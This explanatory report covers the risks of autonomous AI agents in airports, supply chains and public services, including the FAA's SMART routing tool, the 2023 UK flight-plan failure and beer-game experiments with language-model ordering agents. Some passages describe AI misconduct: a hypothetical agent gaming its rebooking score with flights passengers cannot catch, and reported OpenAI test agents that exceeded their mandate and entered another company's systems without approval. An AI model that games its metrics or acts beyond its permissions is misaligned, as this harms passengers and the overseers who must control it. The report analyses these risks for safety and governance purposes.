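# Risks of sovereign AI agents running logistics, airports, manufacturing and public administration

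## What a sovereign AI agent is, and how autonomy, resources and breadth of use affect risk

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools or machines. For example, a system that finds a stranded traveller a new flight, cancels the old ticket, issues the new one and moves on to the next traveller is fully an agent, while a chatbot that only suggests the flight is barely one. A sovereign AI agent also has an open-ended mandate, meaning that it decides and acts without a person approving each action.

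Such agents could work in logistics, airports, manufacturing and public administration. Much of this work belongs to critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. Some of it also involves operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, robots and switches. An error in office work produces a wrong document, but an agent connected to operational technology can move heavy objects by mistake. Most automation in these services is still far from sovereign. It follows fixed rules, makes recommendations while a person decides, or acts alone within one narrow task.

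### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The term "sovereign" in this sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which classifies possible AI systems by the kind of instruction they take. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues a broad and possibly very long-range objective without further commands. Airport staff might ask an oracle which flights to Oslo have seats tonight, or tell a genie to move forty named passengers to the morning departure. They might tell a sovereign to keep stranded passengers moving, and it would continue doing so for months without another instruction.

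Bostrom did not see a fundamental difference between genies and sovereigns, since a genie given a broad enough command behaves much like a sovereign. But the type of system affects which precautions its operators can take. They can isolate an oracle and review its answers before acting on them, but they can't isolate a system whose job is to act in the world. Bostrom was writing about machines far more intelligent than people, but the distinction depends on what a system is given authority to do, and even an agent of modest ability can be given a sovereign's mandate.

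Government strategies often use "sovereign AI" in an unrelated sense, to mean a country's control over the AI it relies on, through domestic data centres, home-grown models and data held under national law. If a ministry runs a domestic chatbot on state-owned machines and a civil servant checks every output, the chatbot is sovereign AI in this sense but not a sovereign agent. An airport that hands its operations to a foreign company's agent may be relying on a sovereign agent that its own country does not control.

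### How much agents can do alone

An agent's ability is usually measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the same task. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the November 2026 update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that the best models can finish tasks of about a working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Performance drops where the work calls for judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Figures from ordinary work are lower too. Without help, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and they fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models, according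 to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Running an airport in a snowstorm is probably more like the companies' messy internal work than like the benchmark tasks.

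### Autonomy, resources and breadth of use

How dangerous an agent is depends on its autonomy, resources and breadth of use, all of which people choose, so its ability alone is a poor guide to the danger. Autonomy is how much the agent does, and for how long, before a person must approve or review its work. Resources are the money, computing power, permissions, data and machines the agent can use. Breadth of use is how many organisations, sectors and people depend on the same agent or the same underlying model.

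Other writers divide the ground differently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, use five dimensions for an AI system acting more or less independently:

- capability, what the system can do in the setting where it works;
- autonomy, how far it selects and carries out actions with little human intervention;
- access, the channels through which it can affect anything;
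- persistence, how long the process continues;
- strategic competence, how well it anticipates other people's responses and adapts to them.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much an agent can change, weighted by how consequential its surroundings are. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

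| | Sienicki and Sienicki | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | autonomy, persistence | autonomy |
| Resources | access | efficacy |
| Breadth of use | no dimension of its own | no dimension of its own |
| No matching factor | capability, strategic competence | goal complexity, generality |

These terms match the three factors only roughly. Sienicki and Sienicki count a person who acts on what the system writes as a form of access, so an agent with no permissions can still have some access. Efficacy depends on the agent's environment as well as its tools. The same action rates higher in a physical setting than in a simulated one, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give controllers of critical infrastructure as an example of the highest grade. Capability has no counterpart among the three factors because it can both reduce and increase risk. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes,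 but it can also do more damage when it pursues the wrong goal.

Breadth of use is how widely an agent is deployed, which is separate from generality, the range of tasks it can do. An agent that only rebooks passengers is very narrow even if every airport in a country runs it. Such an agent can produce systemic effects within its sector if enough operators use it, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel may well be right that highly specialised agents are unlikely to produce them across several sectors. They touch on the problem when they note that efficacy jumps when an agent enters a service with hundreds of millions of users, as do Sienicki and Sienicki when they discuss the weaknesses that deployments share. But breadth deserves separate treatment because operators can't detect it by inspecting their own installations. An airport's installation stays the same when ninety-nine other airports buy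 the same product.

### One airport, then a hundred

Suppose snow cancels forty flights at a single airport and strands 5,000 passengers. An agent proposes a new itinerary for each of them, and ten clerks approve the proposals, each taking a minute. The job lasts a little over eight hours. Suppose too that 2% of the proposals are wrong, perhaps because the agent has misread a connection time, and that the clerks catch half of those. (All these numbers are invented.)

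Even this arrangement offers less protection than it seems to. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. A clerk with a long queue has the authority but little time, so many approvals will be a formality.

**Acting without approval.** Now the airport removes the clerks' approval, and the agent issues 500 tickets a minute. The expected number of wrong tickets before anyone steps in is a simple product:

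wrong tickets = tickets per minute × share that are wrong × minutes until someone notices

With the clerks in place, the airport issues ten tickets a minute and 1% are wrong, so if someone spots the pattern after half an hour, three passengers have bad tickets. Without the clerks, 2% are wrong and the agent issues all 5,000 tickets in ten minutes, so a hundred passengers have bad tickets before the first complaint. The harm done before anyone can intervene is more than thirty times greater, and nearly all of the increase comes from the agent's speed.

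Mistakes also become harder to reverse, though this is less obvious. Staff can undo a wrong booking while the right seat is still free. Ten minutes into a snowstorm, the agent has already given that seat to someone else, so correcting one passenger's booking means unseating another. On the other hand, 4,900 people have a correct ticket within ten minutes instead of waiting up to eight hours, and fewer of them sleep on the floor. An airport manager could reasonably choose the agent based on those figures.

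**A budget and control of gates.** Next the airport lets the agent buy hotel rooms and seats on other airlines, assign gates, and operate the doors and boarding bridges. A spending limit caps the loss from bad purchases, and the airport can recover some of the money later. The gates, doors and bridges are operational technology, so mistakes with them can cause physical harm. The agent's worst mistake used to be a bad ticket, but now it can send an aircraft to an occupied stand or shut a door on a crowded corridor.

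The agent may be no more likely to get any single decision wrong, but it makes more kinds of decision, and some mistakes can injure people, which a refund can't undo. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade Waymo's driverless taxis at 4 out of 5 for efficacy because the cars act directly on the physical world and much of what they do can't be reversed. The rebooking agent moves towards that grade when it is given control of the gates, even though its model hasn't changed. Physical safeguards can limit the risk. For example, an interlock can stop a bridge from moving while an aircraft taxis, whatever the agent decides.

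New resources also give the agent more ways to pursue the same goal. If it controlled the gates, it could hold departing aircraft for passengers with late connections. This would improve its rebooking figures but delay several hundred passengers who didn't need rebooking.

Suppose a hundred airports install the same agent, and each has a one in a hundred chance of a serious agent failure on any given day. The expected number of failures is one a day, whether the failures are independent or have a common cause. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that expected losses add up whether or not the losses are independent, but that dependence can change the chance of severe losses happening together.

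If the hundred airports fail independently, ten or more of them will fail on the same day about once in thirteen million days. If every failure comes from a flaw in the shared model, all hundred will fail together once in a hundred days on average. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several systems fail together because they share a component or a flaw. Real deployments would fall between these two extremes, since airports differ in their data, staff and weather.

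Failures can also spread from one agent to another. One airport's agent might send 600 passengers through a hub, which then runs out of seats, so the hub's agent passes the overflow to a third airport that had been coping until then. This can happen without any faulty component. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to describe this kind of failure. In Perrow's theory, small failures interact in complex, tightly coupled systems and produce a disaster that nobody designed for. Buying agents from several suppliers helps against a shared flaw but does little about overflow between hubs.

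Whether a widespread failure is reversible depends mostly on the fallback, the manual or simpler procedure that keeps a service going when the automated system fails. One airport in trouble can borrow staff from its neighbours and send passengers through other cities. If a hundred airports fail at once, they can't help each other in this way, and if they let their rebooking clerks go years ago, they have no fallback of their own either. Broad use also makes flaws easier to find and fix. A hundred sites will reveal rare faults sooner than one, and a flaw found at one airport can lead to a repair at all hundred, as long as it doesn't appear at all of them at the same time.

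### Systemic and catastrophic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through connected organisations until a whole service or sector stops working, as when a hundred airports cannot rebook any passengers. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, or of lasting damage to society on a comparable scale. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of that scale, and treats existential risk, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk.

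The airport failure is far less severe than that. Some people would miss medical treatment, a few might die, and businesses would lose a lot of money. But within days, staff would be using telephones and spreadsheets to get passengers moving again. A catastrophe would take wider and longer failures, such as electricity or water outages that outlast the reserves of hospitals and food suppliers, in so many places that no region could help another.

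Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path from an initial failure to the worst outcomes into steps: the failure has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, and, after a catastrophe, recovery fails too. Each step needs its own evidence. They apply this to infrastructure and hold that even widespread failure would not by itself establish an existential outcome. This approach is useful because people in the field often treat a software outage as a sign of existential catastrophe to come. Systemic risk is still serious in its own right, since a country can suffer badly from events that leave its long-term future intact.

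### Accidents, misuse and unintended goals

The same bad outcome at the airport can have different causes. In an accident, the agent tries to do what its operators want and fails, for instance by reading 04/05 as April 5 when the airline meant 4 May. In misuse, a person uses the agent to cause harm. For example, an attacker with stolen credentials might tell the agent to cancel large numbers of bookings, and it would do exactly as instructed.

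An agent can also competently pursue a goal its operators did not intend. Suppose the airport scores it on how many stranded passengers hold a new ticket. The agent could raise its score by booking people onto flights that leave before they can reach the gate, because their tickets would be valid and they would count as rebooked. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at raising its score, which is why Chin separates failures of competence from cases where a system succeeds at something nobody wanted. Checks that catch a misread date may miss this problem because the agent's score still looks good.

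People can lose control even if none of these agents gains it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it through disruption by AI far below superintelligence. An airport that can no longer rebook its passengers when the agent stops has lost control in this sense.

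In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond what their operators intended and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without human approval, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026). Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, judged the agents rogue but not truly sovereign. They kept running on OpenAI's own computers and made no attempt to copy themselves or find computing power elsewhere, so someone could have shut them down by cutting the power to those machines as a last resort.

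Ball's standard for sovereignty is stricter than Bostrom's. It requires what the researcher Dawn Song calls a self-sovereign agent, which also obtains the money and computing power it runs on, so that no single person or company can easily stop it. OpenAI's agents don't meet Bostrom's standard either, because they had a test to complete and no open-ended mandate. The rebooking agent at a hundred airports would meet Bostrom's standard but not Ball's, because it runs on a supplier's servers and the supplier can switch it off. Doing so during a snowstorm would leave the airports with whatever fallback they had kept.

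## Airports and airspace: the US air traffic routing tool

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, uses software called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) to predict congestion in the sky and propose ways around it. SMART only makes recommendations, and people decide whether to follow them, so it is far from a sovereign agent and has much less autonomy than the imagined rebooking agent. However, it is already used nationwide.

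### How SMART works

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around the Washington area's three main airports. It added Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville in October, and on 10 November it extended the tool to all 22 centres that direct aircraft flying between airports.

SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, as Ryan reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026). It uses them to predict where too many aircraft will need the same airspace or airport, and it proposes different routes, departure times or arrival orders. The FAA has usually blocked off large rectangles of airspace around bad weather, although thunderstorms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. SMART is meant to help planners use those gaps, according to ABC News' *Questions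 around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026).

The FAA promised in *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, that the tool would identify delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance". Flying's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* put the furthest forecasts at six months. Nobody can predict where a thunderstorm will be six months ahead, so forecasts that early can only help with schedules and typical conditions. The results published so far are about reroutes of individual flights.

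Several people handle a recommendation before it affects a flight. FAA specialists in Washington check it and send it to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards it to a local air traffic facility. Managers there decide whether to adopt it. Airlines can then accept or decline the new route, according to *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (Hurt, 2026). Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

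A startup called Air Space Intelligence supplies SMART under a 12-year contract worth $875 million, which also covers a new data system for the command centre.

By 10 November SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, according to FAA figures that Ryan reports. On average, each flight was 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. The reroutes saved a total of 30 hours of flying in 50 days. They averaged fewer than four a day, but some days were much busier. Delta told Hurt that on 4 November, in Atlanta alone, 29 of its flights took SMART's reroutes around weather, and that FAA facilities in the area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. These figures come from the agency and from an airline that backs the programme, and neither has published a comparison with similar flights planned without SMART. They are reasonable evidence that the tool finds some shorter routes, but they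 don't measure safety.

### Objections and replies

On 9 October Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and more than twenty other members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART. They had seen no safety evaluation or test report, and several sources had told them that frontline staff heard about the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. They also objected to Washington as the test region, because a midair collision there killed 67 people in January 2025.

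The letter asked which AI models SMART uses and how well it works in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. It also asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after their local managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records those overrides. The question about overrides matters because some public accounts say controllers can ignore SMART's advice, while Ryan reports that local management decides. Although SMART is described as advisory, controllers may have less freedom to depart from its plan once a manager has adopted it.

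The controllers' union complained that the FAA had not consulted it on the tool's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). House Democrats feared that the software could interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate" (make up) safety-critical information, and asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine it. Other critics argued that SMART would not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control, according to Rose's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

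The FAA's main reply is that SMART cannot replace controllers or take over an aircraft, and that FAA specialists validate each recommendation before passing it on (Slashdot, *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion*, 2026). The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, argued that better tools would lead to better decisions (The Jerusalem Post, *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*). Representative Don Beyer, an early critic, said that a conversation with Bedford had eased some worries (Graham, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026). A week later, Beyer still helped lead the letter asking for a pause.

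The timing of the expansion is harder to defend, because the FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation before nationwide use but expanded the tool after 50 days. An evaluation is much less useful if the agency makes its decision before finishing it. The FAA's announcement also did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, calls the technology commercially proven because major airlines already use it. That is reasonable evidence that the software works, but an airline plans only its own flights, whereas the FAA's recommendations affect everyone's.

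On 13 November, three days after the expansion, the FAA halted departures across the country for more than four hours. Radar data and communications had become unreliable while more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in old telecommunications equipment. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said SMART could not have contributed because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that give controllers their radar and flight data (Ryan, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). Air Space Intelligence also denied that its products, or their integration with the FAA's systems, had caused the failure. The investigation was still open at the time, but Duffy's argument is plausible. Giving a tool few resources also helps investigators rule it out quickly when something else breaks.

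### From advice to independent action

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI systems by how they divide decisions between people and machines. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, describes three levels, each with two parts. The table applies them to an imaginary routing tool.

| EASA level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
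| 1A | The system helps a person perceive or analyse a situation | It displays expected congestion |
| 1B | The system helps a person choose a decision or action | It proposes a new route |
| 2A | The system carries out tasks under a person's direction | A planner picks the route and the tool sends it to the airline |
| 2B | The system decides and acts on some tasks while a person supervises | The tool sends routes itself and a planner can cancel them |
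| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person steps in when alerted | The tool manages routes all day and calls a planner if it detects a problem |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without human supervision | The tool manages routes with nobody watching |

SMART fits level 1B. The FAA could move it to 2B without changing the model, by letting it send routes straight to airlines and asking staff to cancel the bad ones. A sovereign agent would belong at level 3, but not every level 3 system is sovereign. For example, software that lands a small plane after its pilot collapses might have full control of the aircraft, but only for a few minutes and for one purpose.

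Airports mostly give AI narrow jobs, and none of the systems described here has a mandate to run an airport. Hong Kong's airport has run driverless baggage tractors since 2019, which are some of the most autonomous machines in ordinary airport work. Seattle-Tacoma uses cameras and image recognition from Assaia to follow the servicing of parked aircraft and predict when they will be ready to leave. Heathrow uses an agent built on Salesforce software to answer passengers' questions. United Airlines' ConnectionSaver tool looks for departing flights that can wait for late connecting passengers. It is a limited, real version of the gate-holding in the snowstorm example, and its checks include how the delay would affect other passengers.

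### How advice can become a decision

A tool can officially stay at level 1B while people gradually stop making the decisions themselves. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking other evidence.

In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested how 25 airline pilots responded to automation errors, in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*. In the simulator, the automation sometimes failed without warning to carry out an instruction, such as a change of altitude or heading. The instruments showed the failures, but the pilots missed about 55% of them. The simulator also produced a false engine-fire message that the other instruments contradicted. All the pilots who responded to it shut down the engine, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone would not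 be enough to diagnose a fire.

That experiment had no group working without the automation. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick added one in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored a simulated flight with or without an automated aid, and all of them had the same accurate gauges. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it.

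These experiments are old and were about cockpits, and SMART's reviewers may have more time than a pilot with an engine warning. But expertise probably won't protect them from automation bias. In a 2010 review that the lawmakers' letter cites, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

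The finding about teams matters for SMART because the FAA relies on a chain of reviewers. Suppose the specialists, the command centre and the local managers each catch half of the bad recommendations that reach them. If they all check independently, one bad recommendation in eight gets through. If the second and third reviewers assume that the specialists have already done the work, half get through. (These numbers are invented.)

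Atlanta's facilities accepted 86% of the recommendations on the day Delta described and refused eight. This doesn't show automation bias, since people should accept good advice, and the refusals suggest that someone was checking. The FAA could learn more by comparing how often staff accept recommendations that later turn out to be good with how often they accept bad ones. It would need records of what staff accepted and overrode, which the lawmakers asked about.

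People can also lose the skill to work without the tool. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Planning traffic around a storm is almost entirely mental work, so that skill may fade.

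Traffic growth might matter more than either of these problems, because it affects even staff who stay alert and well trained. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet on the tool, lists capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and new kinds of aircraft among its benefits. Suppose planners can get 40 flights an hour through a busy area without SMART and 50 with it. At first the extra capacity is a margin of safety. Once airlines schedule 50 flights an hour, switching the tool off delays ten more flights every hour, so 30 are waiting after three hours. The manager still has the right to reject SMART's advice, but doing so now causes large and immediate delays, while the danger of following the advice may be uncertain. In practice the tool is then making the decision, even though its EASA level hasn't changed.

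### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, one flight plan stopped the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace. The software followed fixed rules and used no AI, but its failure shows the risk of depending on automation when the backup has the same flaw. An independent panel appointed by the UK Civil Aviation Authority published its final report in November 2024.

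The flight was going from Los Angeles to Paris and would cross UK airspace on the way. NATS, the company that runs UK en route air traffic control, received the plan in two forms: the route that the airline had filed, and a longer list of points along it. Its software had to find the UK part of the route, and it did so in roughly these steps:

1. It used the longer list to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace.
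2. It looked for the same points in the airline's filed route.
3. The exit point wasn't in the filed route, which was allowed, so the software tried the points that came after it.
4. One of those was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The software found DVL in the filed route, but there it meant Devils Lake in North Dakota.

Devils Lake comes long before the UK on a flight from Los Angeles, so the software calculated that the aircraft left UK airspace before entering it. The software had no rule for handling this contradiction. It was designed to stop rather than give controllers data that might be wrong, so it shut itself down.

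The backup system then took over, but it ran the same software, received the same flight plan and shut down for the same reason. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. The problem had not shown up earlier because none of the more than 15 million flight plans processed since 2018 had involved this combination.

Controllers could still see aircraft and talk to pilots, and NATS had about four hours of flight data stored. After that, staff had to enter flight plans by hand. They could enter around 60 an hour, compared with several hundred for the automated system, so NATS cut the number of flights to match. Repairs were slow. A senior engineer on call at home took about an hour and a half to reach the site, and NATS did not ask the software's manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure.

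The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. It was a systemic failure but nowhere near a catastrophe, because NATS reduced traffic to a level that people could handle safely. This fallback had far too little capacity to keep the service going.

### A backup that uses the same AI model

Running two copies of the same program protects a service if one computer breaks, but not if the program receives an input it can't handle, because both copies receive that input. An airport would have the same problem if it backed up one AI agent with another built on the same model, since an unusual situation that misled the first would probably mislead the second. AI models can give different answers to the same question, so the second agent might sometimes get it right by chance, but a safety system shouldn't depend on that.

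An AI backup might also never take over. The UK software detected a contradiction and stopped, which triggered the switch to the backup. A language model given the same confusing route might produce a plausible but wrong plan. With no visible failure to trigger the switch, that plan would go to whoever was supposed to check it. An operator would need a separate test of the agent's output, such as a simple program that rejects any route on which an aircraft leaves a country before entering it.

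Using a different model for the backup would help, though less than one might expect. In the 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

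SMART could have a similar problem. Air Space Intelligence sells planning software to both airlines and the FAA, and the airlines are the last to review SMART's proposed routes. If an airline checks a route with software that shares a model or a data source with SMART, its approval adds little protection. The FAA has not said publicly which models SMART uses, so outsiders can't tell whether this happens.

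For now, the FAA's staff are a better fallback than a second AI model, because they were planning traffic across most of the country without SMART until November 2026. To keep that ability, the agency could have them plan without the tool on some ordinary days and measure how many flights they can handle. It would also have to stop airlines from scheduling far more flights than that, which would mean giving up some of the extra capacity SMART is supposed to create.

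## Logistics: AI agents ordering stock in a supply chain

In several logistics experiments, AI agents order stock without anyone approving the orders, whereas FAA staff can reject what SMART recommends. The experiments simulate a few weeks or months of trading, and each agent decides only how much of one product to order. The agents are more autonomous than SMART but still far from sovereign. Because the experiments put several agents together, they reveal some problems that would not appear in a test of one agent.

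### The beer game

Most of the experiments use a version of the beer game, which Jay Forrester of MIT created to explain swings in production at General Electric. Business schools have taught with it for decades. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, which orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory. Each week every player decides how much to order. Players pay for the stock they hold and for every order they can't fill on time, and they try to keep the total cost of the whole chain low. They can't talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and beer takes weeks to arrive.

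Suppose customers have bought 4 cases a week for months and then start buying 8. The retailer's stock runs down, so it might order 12 cases to meet the new demand and refill its shelves. The wholesaler sees its orders triple and might order 20. The distributor might then order 35, although customers are buying only 8. Players often forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received, so they order it again the following week. When it all arrives, they have more than they need, and orders fall to zero.

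Small changes in demand can grow into large swings in orders further up the supply chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name after noticing that parents bought Pampers at a fairly constant rate while orders to the company rose and fell sharply. The swings force companies to hold more stock and make it hard to plan labour and transport.

### How quickly the swings grow

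Careless players make the bullwhip effect worse, but sensible ones can cause it too. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, analysed a company that follows a standard rule. Each period it forecasts demand by averaging the last p periods. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to a target based on the forecast demand over the lead time L, the number of periods a delivery takes. If demand in each period is independent of demand in the others, then

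variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Variance measures how far a quantity strays from its average. To see where the formula comes from, suppose customers buy one case more than usual this week. The company orders one case to replace it. Its forecast also rises by 1/p, which raises its target by L/p, so it orders another L/p. When this week drops out of the average p weeks later, the target falls back and the company orders L/p less. One extra case has changed two orders, by 1 + L/p and by −L/p. Because demand in each week is independent of the others, the variance of orders is the variance of demand times the sum of the squares of these two numbers, which gives the formula.

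With L = 4 and p = 10, one extra case of demand leads a company to order 1.4 extra cases now and 0.4 fewer later, so the variance of its orders is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12 times that of demand. If four companies in a row do this, each treating the orders it receives as its demand, the variance grows at least 2.12⁴ times, or about 20. The typical swing grows by the square root of this, so the factory's orders vary about four and a half times as widely as customers' purchases.

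The true figure is higher than 20 because only the retailer faces independent demand. The other companies receive orders in which each rise leads to a cut ten weeks later. Following the same rule through all four companies gives about 38. In *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter on the same model, Chen, Drezner and colleagues calculate that the factor for four companies is 9.3 if every company can see what customers buy and forecasts from that. Sharing data therefore removes much of the amplification, but not all.

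The model assumes that average demand and delivery times stay constant and that companies can return unwanted stock for free. The last assumption is unrealistic, but the researchers' simulations suggested that it made little difference. More important, the effect depends on the company updating its forecast. If it kept a fixed target, it would order exactly what its customers bought and pass on no extra variation. An AI agent may follow neither rule, so the formula can't predict its orders.

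### Agents against students

*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) reported on beer games in which four copies of the same language model ran the four companies. In the best arrangement, which used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the agents' costs were 67% lower than those of more than 100 Georgia Tech undergraduates who had played under the same conditions. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reported a best saving of 80%, with a small model called Qwen-3 4B. Even without help, Qwen's costs were 77% below the students' and GPT-5 mini's were 33% below, while those of GPT-4o mini, an older model, were roughly double. Earlier studies found that experienced managers get similar results to students in this game.

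Costs varied widely between runs of the same model, even though the researchers kept the demand and instructions the same across all 30 runs. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. Qwen averaged 1,585, and its worst run cost 2,847. The reported savings imply that the student teams averaged between 6,000 and 7,000, so a company that picked GPT-5 mini for its average could still have a season worse than a typical student team's.

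Differences between runs were small at the retailer, much larger at the distributor and factory, and grew over time. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the agents were creating the swings themselves. One possible cause was the randomness in how language models produce text. To reduce it, the researchers had the model answer each question 10 or even 100 times and used the most common answer, but the orders varied about as much as before. They concluded that the agents had no stable policy for ordering stock and made systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting goods already on the way.

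When each agent could see what customers had bought that week, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 7% for Qwen. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the stronger models did worse than when they saw only that week's purchases. This would not be expected from Chen and colleagues' model, in which companies always forecast better with more data.

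Limiting the agents' resources also helped. A spending cap cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, mainly because it stopped agents from placing enormous orders after running out of stock. In a test with Qwen, a cap of twice total customer demand reduced the cost of the worst run by 45%. But choosing the cap is difficult. If a medical supplier based it on an ordinary year's sales, its agent might not be able to buy enough during an epidemic.

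The largest improvement came from training. Long and colleagues trained Qwen on simulated games, rewarding orders that led to lower costs than in other games. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and its worst from 2,847 to 1,353. This worked when all four companies in the chain contributed to training one shared model. When the researchers trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone, the chain performed worse than with no training. Real supply chains are more like the second case, since a retailer has little reason to share its cost records with its supplier's supplier.

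### Newer models and a simpler rule

An agent that orders stock better than students may still do worse than an ordinary formula, which a company could use instead. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) compared much newer models with such a formula. Each supply chain had an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer, with a port between the factory and the importer. Four copies of a model ran each chain for 40 simulated days. The prompts never mentioned the beer game, to make the models less likely to rely on what they had read about it.

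All four models ran the supply chain at a lower cost than a rule that imitates how people order, but at a cost 4% to 77% higher than a simple rule with a fixed stock target. The fixed-target rule had some advantage, because the researchers had tuned its targets on 400 other simulated runs, while the agents had little time to reason. But a company could tune a rule in the same way, and the rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

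Joo and colleagues then added a typhoon. On day 11 every company learned that the port had a 50% chance of closing. On day 15 an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%, and on day 17 the port either closed for three days or stayed open. For cases where the update raised the chance, the table compares the agents' extra orders with those of a chain whose importer stocks up by exactly the expected shortage. It also gives the warnings' average effect on cost across all cases, whether or not the port closed.

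| Model | Cost in normal weather, against the simple rule | Extra orders, against the expected-shortage chain | Effect of the warnings on average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% higher | 0.9 times | about 3% higher |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% higher | 1.8 times | about 4% higher |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% higher | 3.3 times | about 7% higher |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% higher | 2.4 times | about 16% higher |

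The increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance, since the experiment used only ten patterns of demand. Both Claude models did worse with the warnings in all ten. The warnings didn't measurably help any of the four models, even when the port closed. There was little to gain, because the best response the researchers tested, a small extra stock held only by the importer, saved about 1%.

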